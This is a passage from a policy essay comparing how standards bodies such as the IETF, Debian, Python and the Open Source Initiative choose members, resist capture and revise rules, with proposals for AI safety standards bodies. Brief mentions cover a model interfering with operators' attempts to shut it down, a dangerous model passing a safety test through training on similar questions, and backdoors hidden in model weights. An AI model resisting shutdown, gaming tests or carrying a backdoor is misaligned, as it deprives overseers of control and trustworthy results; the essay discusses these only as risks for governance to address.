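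Online attendance made the pool of volunteers larger and easier to flood. Qualifying used to take three trips of about five days each, and now takes only logging in to one session at each of three meetings. Duke thinks people would notice a crowd of unfamiliar names, since attending three meetings takes at least eight months. But online attendance also lets one person qualify under several identities, which he thinks is much harder to detect because it needs no accomplices.

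The committee discusses candidates in confidence so that people can speak frankly about their colleagues. As a result, outsiders can check that the ten members came from a fair draw, but not whether they chose well.

### Removing a leader

Twenty people who would qualify for the Nominating Committee can petition to remove a leader, provided that no more than two of them share an employer. The Internet Society's president must then appoint a chair for a recall committee and may not judge the complaint. The organisers draw the recall committee's voting members by lot, as they do for the Nominating Committee, but exclude the petitioners and the leader in question. Removing the leader requires three-quarters of the votes.

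People have seldom used the recall procedure. In November 2012 Olafur Gudmundsson petitioned to remove a man who had been absent from two administrative bodies for over three months and could not or would not resign, according to the IETF mailing list's *Recall Petition Submission* (2012). When somebody questioned whether one signatory was eligible, Gudmundsson supplied two more names and asked people to stop signing, because signatories could not serve on the recall committee. The president, St. Amour (2012), replied that she would appoint a chair shortly.

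The recall procedure's clearest use was against an absentee. Twenty signatures are hard to collect when the target is a popular director or a powerful company's employee, and the signatories' names are public. The threat of recall may still have some effect, because leaders know that their colleagues could start one without anyone's permission. MCP's users have no equivalent procedure.

### Python and Kubernetes

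Projects that do have an electorate can combine voting with employer limits. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, gave up his role as its "benevolent dictator for life" in July 2018. The core developers replaced him with an elected steering council of five, of whom at most two may work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates share an employer, the sixth-placed candidate replaces whichever of the three has the fewest votes. If a change of job breaks the limit during a term, somebody has to resign, which is stricter than the IETF's rule.

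Active contributors to Kubernetes elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. No employer may hold more than a third of the seats, so each is limited to two. The limit matters most to Google, which started Kubernetes and would otherwise have the strongest claim to run it.

A limit of two seats per company lets one company hold a fifth of the IETF's committee but two-fifths of Python's council, where two companies could hold four of the five seats. Voters can refuse to elect such a council, a safeguard that a lottery lacks. But a large employer's staff can vote for one another in an election, while in a lottery they can only put their names forward.

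### Where a constant came from

None of these limits would have stopped the NSA from getting Dual EC adopted. NIST approved this random-number generator in 2006 and withdrew it in 2014. The NSA did not need many committee seats, because other members trusted its expertise and did not insist on an answer to an awkward question.

Programs that encrypt messages need numbers that an eavesdropper can't guess. The Dual EC generator produced them from two published constants. Someone who chose both constants together could know a secret relationship between them and use it to predict all later output from a short stretch. Nobody else could tell from the constants whether anyone knew such a secret.

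A committee that writes standards for the American financial industry did the first drafting, with the NSA and NIST both taking part. In 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked a fellow drafter where one of the constants came from. The drafter replied that the NSA had rejected generating it in a way that others could check, and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public. Early the next year two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent that described how such constants could conceal a key and how to prevent this. Some of the people closest to the standard therefore understood the danger well before the two Microsoft researchers demonstrated it in public in 2007. NIST kept the generator in the standard with the same constants and added instructions for anyone who wanted to make their own.

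Commercial incentives helped Dual EC spread. The security company RSA had made it the default in one of its toolkits, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA 10 million dollars under a contract that included this. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its product. In September 2013, the New York Times had reported, citing internal NSA memos, that the agency eventually became the standard's sole editor.

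Others can exploit a weakness of this kind, not only whoever planted it. In December 2015 Juniper disclosed that somebody had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced a Dual EC constant with one of their own, which would have let them read the traffic the firewalls were protecting.

American law required NIST to consult the NSA about such standards. This was reasonable because the NSA employed many of the country's best cryptographers. An outside panel that reviewed the affair in 2014 urged NIST to hire more cryptographers of its own, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. The panel did not recommend ending the relationship.

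A simpler rule, that arbitrary values be chosen publicly and at random, would also have helped. In February 2003 the office that assigns the internet's names and numbers needed a short prefix to mark domain names in non-Latin scripts. It picked the prefix with an early version of Eastlake's method, so that nobody could guess the choice and register names in advance. The committee drafting Dual EC could have chosen its constants the same way. If a proposer refuses to make a public random choice that has no downside, that is a good reason to reject the proposal.

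The IETF's lists at least show which officials are taking part. The 2025 volunteers for its Nominating Committee include people who listed their employer as the NSA, the US Defense Department or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, though the three from Britain gave only the initial of their surnames. Disclosure lets others weigh what these participants say, but it cannot reveal a purpose that somebody wants to hide. Opponents of the ML-KEM draft weighed participants' affiliations in this way when they accused the NSA of steering it.

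### Do Not Track

Do Not Track failed even though everyone knew what the advertisers wanted, so hidden motives had little to do with it. It was a browser setting that told websites the user did not want companies to follow her from site to site. Sending the signal was easy. In September 2011 the W3C set up a working group to define what a website should do when it received the signal. Advertising companies, browser makers, researchers and privacy campaigners all joined.

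Advertisers and privacy campaigners could not agree on what "tracking" meant. The advertising industry was willing to stop using people's browsing history to choose advertisements for them, but wanted to keep collecting much of the data. Privacy campaigners thought the collection was the problem. Then Microsoft announced in 2012 that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal unless the user turned it off, and advertisers argued that a default setting did not express the user's choice.

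In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the industry's main proposal. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped invent Do Not Track, left that month because he saw no prospect of agreement. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the industry, left in September and complained that two years of talks had not settled even the basic questions. The remaining members eventually finished the group's documents, but few companies honoured the signal, and the W3C closed the group in January 2019 because so few had adopted its work.

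The advertisers had a fair point that a technical consortium was an odd place to settle privacy policy. They could get what they wanted without capturing the group, because they could continue as before if there was no agreement. They therefore lost nothing by staying until the chairs ruled against them and then leaving. Giving campaigners more seats would not have changed that.

Global Privacy Control, a very similar signal launched in 2020 by a group of researchers, browser makers and publishers, has done better with legal backing. California's privacy rules require many businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid 1.2 million dollars to settle the state attorney general's allegations, which included ignoring such signals. The advertising industry can still argue about the details, but leaving the discussion does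 not exempt it from the rule.

### Who sits on the European AI committee

The companies that JTC 21's standards will bind also help write them. A Corporate Europe Observatory investigation published in January 2025 found that 55 per cent of the 143 committee members it counted worked for companies or consultancies, and about 9 per cent came from civil society. The European Commission, however, cites an unpublished questionnaire in which more than half of the experts came from outside industry.

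Both figures could be right. A consultant who advises technology companies and calls himself independent would be counted as industry in the first survey but not in the second. The two surveys also took place at different times and may not have covered the same people. Outsiders can't tell whether both figures are right without a public list of experts and their clients.

Campaign groups face practical obstacles that matter little to a large company. An expert usually has to join through a national standards body, and some of these bodies charge a fee. The work takes years, and much of it is in technical English. A small organisation may have to choose between paying a lawyer to follow one clause and running a campaign. The consumer, union, environmental and small-business groups that the EU pays to take part can comment but not vote.

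The IETF is easier to join, since its mailing lists are open and it has long offered free remote attendance to people who need it. That hasn't produced a balanced membership either. Free attendance helps people who already have the time, but those whose employers pay for their time still have a large advantage.

### Choosing people for an AI safety body

Suppose a body that writes safety tests for AI models draws ten people by lot, as the IETF does, to appoint its chairs and appeal panel. A hundred people volunteer. Three large AI developers employ 25 of them each, and the other 25 each have a different employer, such as a university or testing organisation. Under the IETF's limit of two people per employer, six of the ten people drawn would come from the three developers about 78 per cent of the time.

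The IETF's limit works best when employers have different interests. Cisco and Huawei are rivals, and each gains from a protocol that the other can't tailor to its own products. Three rival AI developers, however, might all prefer a test that is cheaper to pass.

The body should therefore treat all the companies that the norm will bind, and any company that owns a large share of one, as a single employer. The developers would then have two seats between them. Their engineers could still draft tests, comment and appear as witnesses, because the body needs their knowledge much more for that work than for choosing a fair-minded chair.

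The drawback is that 25 outsiders would have to fill at least eight seats every year, and they might soon tire of it. Few people outside the companies have tested the largest models, and some of those who have depend on the companies for access or money. A government could widen the pool by paying for research posts and giving outside testers a legal right to examine models. Until it does, ordinary appointment by a public authority, with the same limit on the developers' seats, would probably be more useful than a random draw.

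Eligibility to vote for leaders should depend on evidence of work. If attendance were enough, a company could qualify hundreds of its staff in a year by having them log in to three meetings.

Disclosure would transfer most easily, and it should go further than it does at the IETF. A researcher who left an AI company last year may still own shares worth more than her new salary, so listing only her current employer would mislead people. Members should declare shares, grants, clients and recent jobs in a public register and update it when these change. A register would cost a committee such as JTC 21 almost nothing. For cases where a job change breaks an employer limit, Python's rule is the better one to copy.

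Paid public-interest seats would also be worth having, but the companies should not choose who gets them. A regulator could collect a levy from developers and use it to pay members close to the rate industry pays its own experts. Those members would also need to see the test results. A consumer group with a seat but no data can only ask questions, which the companies can decline to answer. The experience of Do Not Track suggests that even well-paid members would achieve little if the companies could walk out and carry on as before. Legislators would have to set a rule for that case, as California did.

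Seats on a body that sets safety rules should not be for sale. This may soon matter for MCP, if its maintainers have to decide whether an agent must ask a person before it deletes files or spends money. Companies that sell agents would bear some of the burden of a strict rule. The Agentic AI Foundation could at least reserve board seats for users, as the CNCF does for other groups, and let MCP's maintainers remove a lead maintainer, as PyTorch's maintainers can.

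Covert steering would be the hardest form of capture to prevent. In a safety test, the equivalent of an unexplained constant would be a pass mark or set of questions that one developer supplied and nobody else could account for. The committee should refuse any number unless the proposer shows it where the number came from, or shows a small cleared panel if the explanation is dangerous to publish. The committee could also write far more test questions than it needs, publish an encrypted copy so that nobody can alter them, and use the results of a public lottery to choose which ones each model has to answer. A company that had helped write the questions would then know no more than anyone else about which ones would be chosen.

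## How norms are corrected and kept current

Even a committee that no company controls can adopt a bad rule, or a good one that goes out of date. Someone then has to change the text, and everyone who follows it needs to know which version applies and who agreed to the change.

### Texts that stay as published

The IETF never edits an RFC after publication. Engineers who want to change a standard write a new RFC that "updates" part of the old one or "obsoletes" all of it. The old text stays online under its own number, so someone repairing a twenty-year-old device can look up the rules its designers followed.

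The IETF records small mistakes in a public list of errata. Anyone can report one, and a reviewer, usually an area director, verifies it, rejects it or holds it until somebody next revises the standard. The reviewer may verify a report only if the text failed to express what the IETF had agreed at the time. Someone who wants to change a rule because they have learned something new, or because they never liked it, has to propose a new RFC. Corrected copies have no official standing. One copy of *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) includes a verified correction and carries a warning that readers may not use it as a reference.

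The drawback is that readers may have to assemble the current rules from many documents. According to the minutes in *procon* (2025), more than 20 RFCs had changed the IETF's basic rules on standards and working groups by July 2025, making it difficult to tell what the current rules were. One draft listed in *Process Document Consolidation (procon) Internet Drafts* would replace seven RFCs.

Housley and colleagues changed two of these rules in 2011. The group merged the top two of the three maturity levels, because the vast majority of standards never left the first. A standard now needs only one promotion, which requires at least two independent implementations in wide use. Housley and colleagues also dropped a 1996 rule that the IETF should conduct yearly reviews of any standard that had spent two years below the top level. The reviews had never taken place, and nobody had noticed any harm.

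The IETF kept a review rule for fifteen years without following it. Nothing happened to a standard when its review was skipped, so nobody had a pressing reason to hold one. A safety body that writes "review annually" into its rules could easily fail to follow it too.

### Making designers answer a question

In 1990 an RFC included a section called "Security Considerations" for the first time. It read "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." The section was optional until October 1993, when a single sentence in the instructions for RFC authors made it compulsory.

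Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues (*Thou Shalt Discuss Security*, 2019) trained software to recognise paragraphs that warn of security problems and ran it on 8,437 RFCs. After the 1993 rule, authors wrote more about security and covered more topics, inside and outside the compulsory section. Coverage improved again after *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) gave detailed advice. Authors now had to discuss each attack on a list, including eavesdropping and message tampering, or explain why they had left it out.

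This is a before-and-after comparison, and engineers would probably have worried more about security in those years anyway because the internet was becoming commercial. It also measures what authors wrote, so it cannot show that their protocols were safer. Still, a rule that requires a page of writing can be worthwhile even if it achieves little.

The IETF used a similar method after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that showed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. In May 2014 the IETF published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), which covers indiscriminate, very large-scale surveillance, including the collection of data about who is communicating with whom. The RFC calls this an attack in a technical sense, because it defeats the intentions of the people communicating,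 without their agreement. The watcher's motive doesn't matter, since a protocol cannot let in a well-meaning watcher while keeping out a criminal who uses the same method.

Under the RFC, designers need "a good answer" if someone asks whether such monitoring is relevant to their work and how they have considered it. They don't have to add a section or use any particular defence. Farrell and Tschofenig did not specify defences because these would change over time.

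Farrell later recalled, in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii and colleagues), that the last call drew more than 1,000 emails. Most participants agreed with the message, but some objected to writing it into the IETF's rules. Engineers then designed TLS 1.3 to hide more of the opening exchange between a browser and a website, and wrote protocols to encrypt the lookups that turn a site's name into an address. Farrell, who helped write RFC 7258, calls the change to TLS a fairly direct result of the leaks. The RFC's effect is hard to separate from that of the anger that produced it, but it gave working groups a document to cite, and they have since used it to justify further work on privacy.

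TLS 1.3 still revealed the name of the website a person was visiting. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide it. The standard was published in March 2026 after seven years and 25 revisions, according to Feisty Duck's *Encrypted Client Hello Approved for Publication*. The argument continues. *ECH Deployment Considerations* (Campling, 2026) points out that network operators use the visible name to enforce security and compliance policies. Farrell and Tschofenig had expected such conflicts and wrote that making networks unmanageable was not an acceptable way to stop surveillance.

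Farrell himself complains that engineers have not applied the principle to advertising companies, though he considers some of their data collection pervasive monitoring too. Many of the engineers work for these companies, and a compulsory question does little if they would rather not ask it about their own employer.

The method would transfer well to AI. Anyone proposing a safety test could be required to include a section on how a dangerous model might pass it, for instance because the developer trained it on similar questions or because users can give it new tools after release. Reviewers could then send back any proposal with only a disclaimer that it does not discuss the issue.

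### Debian's "editorial" change

In January 2004 Andrew Suffield proposed a revision of Debian's Social Contract that he described in *GR* (2004) as correcting "linguistic errors". The old contract promised that Debian would remain "100% free software", and the new one changed this to "100% free", as InternetNews' *Sarge in Debian Toybox Until 2005?* reported. The vote attracted little interest. At the halfway point 99 people had voted, compared with 303 at the same stage of the previous resolution, according to Manoj Srivastava's *Second Call for Votes* (2004). The change passed by 174 votes to 39, when Debian had 911 developers.

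The day after voting closed, Debian's release manager, Anthony Towns, announced that he could no longer exempt documentation and firmware from the free software guidelines. Firmware is the code that runs inside a device such as a Wi-Fi card, and manufacturers often supply it without source code. Towns had allowed such non-free material because the contract covered only software, but the amended contract no longer contained that word. He did not expect to finish removing the material from Sarge, Debian's next version, that year. O'Regan explained in *Debian dumps drivers, documentation* that developers would have to split the firmware from the kernel and rewrite the installer.

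When a developer protested that the resolution's title had described its changes as editorial, Towns replied on Debian's mailing list that only the contents of a resolution counted. Another developer thought the new wording changed nothing, and told Towns he was entitled to his reading but should not blame it on the voters. Petter Reinholdtsen remarked that people in politics use the word "editorial" to pass controversial changes unnoticed. Stephen (2004) noted that only 214 developers had voted, compared with 482 in the leader election.

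By Towns's own account, the proposers believed that the contract had always covered documentation and firmware, and they wanted to settle the point, so they were probably not trying to trick anyone. Many voters evidently had not realised how settling it would affect the next release.

Ian Jackson argued that Debian could not release Sarge unless the developers waived or amended the contract, and that either would take another three-to-one vote. Steve Langasek, who had seconded the original change, posted a text to suspend that change. The second vote drew 396 developers. The table gives the count from Srivastava's *Results for Sarge Release Schedule in view of GR 2004-003* (2004).

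| Option | Votes for and against, compared with "Further discussion" | Majority needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the change until Sarge is out | 339–45 | 3 to 1 | Won |
| Postpone it until September 2004 | 293–78 | 3 to 1 | Passed, but lost to the winner |
| Add an apology to the contract | 270–93 | 3 to 1 | Failed |
| Adopt a "transition guide" as a founding document | 258–106 | 3 to 1 | Failed |
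| Restore the old wording | 255–110 | 3 to 1 | Failed |
| Reaffirm the new wording | 155–188 | Simple | Failed |

The developers would not endorse the new wording, but they lacked the three-to-one majority needed to remove it. If restoring the old text had been the only remedy available, a change that 174 people had voted for would have survived even though 255 were willing to undo it. The three-to-one rule did not alter the outcome, because postponing the change beat every other option in head-to-head comparisons. The change took effect after Debian released Sarge in June 2005.

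A supermajority requirement stops a change that a large minority opposes. It didn't stop this one because few people saw anything to oppose, and afterwards it made the mistake harder to undo. Two simple precautions might have helped. The IETF has a reviewer decide whether a proposed erratum really is a correction, but nobody at Debian had to approve calling the change "editorial". Whoever applies a rule could also be required to publish, before the vote, what they would do differently if the change passed, since Towns's announcement would have been far more useful two weeks earlier.

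### Firmware again

Debian voted on firmware in 2006 and 2008, and both times let the next release go ahead. By 2022 many new laptops needed non-free firmware to get online, so people who used Debian's official installer could be left without a network connection. Steve McIntyre raised the problem on his blog that April and proposed a General Resolution in August.

McIntyre's text would have put firmware into a single official installer without changing the Social Contract, so it needed only a simple majority. Russ Allbery proposed the same installer plus one new sentence in the contract, which would permit Debian's official media to include firmware that hardware requires. Changing the contract required a three-to-one majority. Voters preferred Allbery's text to McIntyre's by 229 to 72, and McIntyre ranked Allbery's first, as he explained in *Firmware again* (2022). Allbery's text passed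 by 289 to 63, according to Debian. A text reaffirming that an installer with non-free software was not part of Debian failed by 135 to 197.

Voters could therefore have avoided the supermajority, but by a wide margin they chose the option that required it. Because the ballot was ranked, McIntyre's text would still have been available if Allbery's amendment had fallen short of three to one, so voters who wanted the firmware did not risk losing it by supporting the amendment.

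The vote was closer on whether to keep the old installer, which contained no firmware. An option that amended the contract in the same way but kept both installers lost to Allbery's by 169 to 163. Jackson pointed out on Debian's mailing list that nobody had proposed amending the contract and keeping both installers while recommending the one with firmware. He thought such an option would have won. That is plausible, because between the two options that left the contract alone, voters preferred recommending the installer with firmware to offering only that one, by 170 to 158.

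The new sentence only permits firmware, though. The number of installers appears in an accompanying statement, so Debian could restore the second installer by simple majority without changing the contract.

### How AI companies rewrite their own rules

AI companies can change their frontier safety frameworks without a vote. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework it had published in December 2023. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left it to its ordinary usage rules. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

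By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it would test for in September 2025, along with the risk that a model would interfere with its operators' attempts to shut it down.

Anthropic narrowed its security requirements on 14 May 2025, so that the next tier of protection no longer had to stop certain insiders with advanced access to its systems. Eight days later it applied that tier to a new model, Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 it dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if the required safeguards were not ready. It argued that a company pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. The revised policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

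None of the three companies released a draft for public comment. OpenAI's internal safety group reviews changes to its framework. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also showed a draft of the 2026 version to Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Everyone else learned of the changes when the companies published them. California's SB 53 requires an explanation of the changes, but it may come up to thirty days later. By contrast, Debian's developers get at least two weeks to debate any proposal before they vote on it.

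Companies do need to revise these texts. The first frameworks were partly guesses, written before anyone had run many of the tests, and openly withdrawing an old promise is better than quietly breaking it. But the promise to pause mattered most when keeping it would hurt the company, and outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that the company can withdraw at that point.

### Eighteen months, thirty-two times

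Committees that consult properly have the opposite problem. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If they double every *T* months and a norm takes *d* months to agree, they grow in the meantime by a factor of

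2^(*d* ÷ *T*)

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an 18-month process spans five doublings, a factor of 32. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time between 2019 and 2025 at around seven months, which gives much smaller factors.

| Time taken to agree | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3 times |
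| 18 months | 32 times | 6 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |

In March 2025, the best models could complete tasks that take people about an hour. Suppose a committee had then begun an 18-month process to develop a test whose hardest tasks took people eight hours, which would have looked generous. Eight hours is three doublings from one hour. At the faster doubling rate, models would have outgrown the test in about eleven months, well before the committee finished, while at the slower rate they would have taken 21 months. METR itself had to build longer tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

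The figure of 32 is only approximate. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months means doubling about every 4.2 months, or growing about 19-fold during an 18-month process. METR also warns that the trend depends on which tasks it includes, and by January 2026 it had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

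A model's danger does not grow in proportion to its time horizon. A model that can work for 32 hours on a program may be no better than its predecessor at explaining how to grow a virus. Rules that name a particular test, score or amount of computing power go out of date quickly, while a rule on who must hear about an accident, and how soon, would hardly date at all.

Formal notice periods cause little of the delay. An IETF document's two last calls can take as little as a month in total, and so can an entire Debian resolution. Debian repaired the damage of April 2004 in under ten weeks because developers only had to choose among a few short texts. RFC 7258 took six months from the meeting that discussed it to publication, while the work on hiding website names took seven years. A safety body could move faster if it kept the parts that need frequent changes small and let people vote on them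 separately.

### Expiry dates and triggers

Unlike the IETF's annual reviews, which could be skipped without consequence, an expiry date takes effect even if nobody acts. Internet-Drafts already expire after six months. But letting a safety norm expire could reward companies that delay talks on its replacement, so a fallback rule in law should apply from the day the norm expires.

Voluntary deadlines are weaker. In February 2025 the AI company xAI published a draft framework and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

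A capability trigger ties a rule to what models can do instead of to a date. Frontier safety frameworks already use such triggers, and a standards body could use them to reopen its own text. For example, if any model on the market solved four-fifths of the tasks in a test, the committee would have to publish a harder version within ninety days. This rule would have prompted a revision of the eight-hour test above, however fast models improved.

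Triggers work only if someone has written the next stage before a model reaches it. In its first framework, Anthropic promised to define the tests for its next tier before it trained a model that belonged in the current one, but later versions omitted this promise. Triggers also depend on measurement, so a developer that controls the testing has some control over when they fire.

### Fixed aims, quick annexes, and who may loosen them

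RFC 7258 has lasted for twelve years partly because it sets an aim and leaves the methods to later documents. An AI norm could do the same. A legislature might bar companies from releasing a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. An annex would list the test tasks, the number of attempts the model gets and the tools it may use, and an expert panel could change the annex in weeks.

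Debian tried a looser arrangement in August 2026. It says its statement on AI-assisted work describes the project's position at the time of the vote, and that this position can evolve without another resolution. This saves volunteers a vote every few months. But the text does not specify who decides when the position has changed, so anyone who disagrees with part of the statement can argue that it is out of date.

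A safety annex would need tighter control, because making a test easier would loosen the annex's aim. The panel should run the old and new versions of any revised test on the same models and publish both sets of results. If a model that failed the old test passes the new one, the revision has loosened the norm, whatever it is called. A small majority of the panel could tighten a test immediately. Loosening one should require a three-to-one majority and a month's public notice, and the looser test should not apply to a model that has already started testing. That last condition would rule out changes like the one Anthropic made eight days before it needed the new tier.

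Companies could fairly object that such a rule only lets standards get stricter. A test that wrongly flags harmless models would be hard to remove, just as a vote of 255 to 110 was not enough to restore Debian's old wording. The IETF's distinction between an erratum and a new decision would help. If two independent laboratories showed that a test did not measure what its authors had said it measured, a reviewer outside the panel could suspend it for ninety days while the panel repaired it. The previous version would apply in the meantime. A company that merely found the test too expensive would still have to win the three-to-one vote.

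## A trial run on AI: defining open-source AI

Open-source bodies have already tried to write a norm for AI, in a hurry and with some of the companies it would affect taking part. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a definition of open-source AI. Six months later, a Debian developer tried to settle much the same question by General Resolution.

Both had to decide what counts as the source code of an AI model. The Open Source Definition asks for source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, which for ordinary software is the text people wrote. But people don't write a model's weights; a computer adjusts them during training on a large collection of text, images or other data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. To rebuild it or find out what went into it, they would also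 need the training code and the data. Many developers publish the weights and keep the data private, and people disagreed about whether such a model is open source.

### Two years of drafting

According to its own report, the Open Source Initiative began the process in 2022 with podcasts and panel discussions. It first planned to draft the text during 2024 and finish in 2025, much as the Free Software Foundation had consulted on version 3 of its General Public License. The organisations it approached all thought this too slow, because companies were already misusing the term "open-source AI" and European regulators might define it without them. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required support from developers, deployers, end users and people affected by AI, and examples of existing systems that met the definition.

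The OSI hired the firm Do Big Good to run a co-design process, in which people with different stakes in a decision help draft it. Participants at workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa adapted the four freedoms of free software to AI, so that anyone may use, study, modify and share an AI system. Critics complained that people who could not travel had no say, and most of the later work took place online.

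In February 2024 the OSI formed four groups with a total of 32 members. Each group studied one system: the language models Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia, and OpenCV, a computer vision toolkit. The members voted on which components people need to exercise each freedom. Staff added up the votes, left training data off the list of required components and published a draft based on that list in March.

Volunteers then tested the drafts on 13 systems. Most could not find the documents they needed to finish. Pythia, OLMo, T5, Amber and CrystalCoder passed, although the developer of the last two had reviewed its own models. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

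Anyone could comment on the drafts in an online forum or at the 21 town halls that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) lists on its process page. A release candidate needed at least two supporters from each of six stakeholder groups, and the final version needed five from each. The board approved version 1.0, and the OSI published it on 28 October 2024.

### What version 1.0 asks for

Under the Open Source Initiative's final text, a developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. The developer need not release the training data, but must provide information about it that is "sufficiently detailed" for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". This includes a description of all the training data, even data that cannot be shared, with an explanation of where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer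 must also list where others can get any of the data that is available to download or buy.

This clause became stricter while public comments were coming in, perhaps because of them. The first release candidate of *The Open Source AI Definition* required "a detailed description" of the data, and the second required "the complete description".

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, written by its staff, says developers must share any data that others may lawfully copy and pass on. The definition has no such clause. A developer who had compiled a legally shareable dataset might read the definition, describe the dataset carefully and keep it private.

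It is also unclear who would object, since the OSI reviews legal terms and does not certify individual AI systems. Anyone can check a licence by reading it, but someone who doubts that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system" might have to train one to find out, which for a large model takes a data centre.

### Should the data be compulsory?

Within days, Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy argued in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (Kuhn, 2024) that the public cannot reproduce the science behind these systems without the training sets. A participant in the OSI's forum gave the example of a researcher who thinks she has improved the method behind a speech-recognition model. Because the original data is private, she trains a new version on her own data. If the new version does better, she can't tell whether her method or her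 data made the difference. Another participant warned that developers can hide a backdoor that nobody will find by examining the model's weights.

The OSI replied that developers often cannot legally share data they were allowed to train on. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records. European copyright law sometimes lets people train on protected works but not redistribute them, as an article from All Things Open points out. If open-source developers could use only data they were free to republish, they would always have less of it than commercial rivals.

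This is a good argument for letting people build such models, but it doesn't show that the models should carry the label. Some critics proposed a second label instead. Sam Johnston, who was working on an open-source AI project, suggested names such as "Open Source AI Lite" in *The Missing Third Leg*. The Linux Foundation already has a framework that grades models in three tiers, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes openness in European technology policy, supported the OSI partly because it rejected such grades and wanted a yes-or-no test, since users either have the four freedoms or don't. But two labels, each with its own yes-or-no test, would have kept that distinction clear.

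The OSI's trial weakened its case for the exception. One of its representatives reported on the forum that the developers who released their training code and data-processing code were also the ones who released their datasets. If that pattern held for the five models that passed, all five would also have passed under a rule requiring public access to the data. A rule requiring open licences for the data would have been harder to meet. Pythia's dataset, for example, faces a legal challenge in the United States. But Johnston was asking only for access, not open licences. The exception therefore mainly helped models that the OSI had not yet found, such as the medical ones, and the trial was too small to show how many there would be.

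Kuhn did not claim to know the right rule. He thought finding one might take experts at least a decade, and that the OSI should have published its text as recommendations in the meantime. He argued that once companies rely on version 1.0, the OSI will find it almost impossible to tell them their systems no longer qualify.

### Twenty votes or twenty-eight

In September 2024 Johnston went back to the working groups' ballots. The OSI had put them on a public spreadsheet, with each member's initials. A member could vote that a component was needed for any of the four freedoms, and staff added the four totals together. They then compared each component's score with the average score, which they called μ:

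- at least 2μ: required
- 1.5μ to 2μ: likely required
- μ to 1.5μ: maybe required
- below μ: likely not required, or not required

An OSI representative counted 20 votes for training data, which made it a "maybe". Johnston counted 28. The difference came from the Llama 2 group, the only one whose members could cast a vote of minus one, which could cancel a vote from another group. The OSI admitted that it had overlooked this. It removed the negative votes, counted again and reported that the result was the same.

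Johnston's figures support the OSI on that point. He lists 27 components and 529 votes, an average of 19.6 votes per component, so the threshold for "likely required" was 29.4 and training data would have stayed a "maybe". Training data was only two votes short, but some of his entries look like parts of a single component, such as training code. Merging them would raise the average and put training data further below the threshold.

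Adding the totals for the four freedoms together was a worse fault in the method than the negative votes. An open-source system has to grant all four freedoms, so a component that is essential to any one of them should be required. If all 32 members had agreed that training data was essential for studying a system but irrelevant to the other three freedoms, it would have scored 32, well below the 39 or so needed for "required". Inference code, which runs the model, scored 43 because people need it for nearly everything.

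Johnston counted 15 votes for the view that studying a system requires its training data. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in the Llama 2 group, described the split as roughly even and asked the OSI not to claim that the groups had agreed. He thought the details of the vote were a distraction and that the board had made a political decision, which it was entitled to make. In its report, the OSI concedes that staff drew the line between "maybe" and "likely required" arbitrarily, to see which systems would pass.

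### Who took part, and who paid

The OSI counted more than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries. Over 40 per cent were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, and over 30 per cent were women, transgender or nonbinary. That is a much wider mix than the IETF's mailing lists attract. The OSI also counted nearly all the volunteers as "subjects" of AI, because their data had gone into AI systems or the systems had affected them.

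By that test, almost anyone with an internet connection is a subject. Kuhn asked where the painters, novelists and musicians were whose work fills the training sets, and we can't tell from the OSI's figures. Open Future, which was friendlier to the definition, made a milder version of the complaint in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*. It thought software developers had a good starting point, but that the question of data also concerned people in education, research and culture.

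Other critics suspected the OSI's sponsors of influencing the definition. A participant in the forum thread *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* listed Google, Microsoft, GitHub, Intel and Meta among the OSI's most generous backers and complained that the companies made their arguments in private. Two of the eight people in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta. Johnston called the outcome corporate capture.

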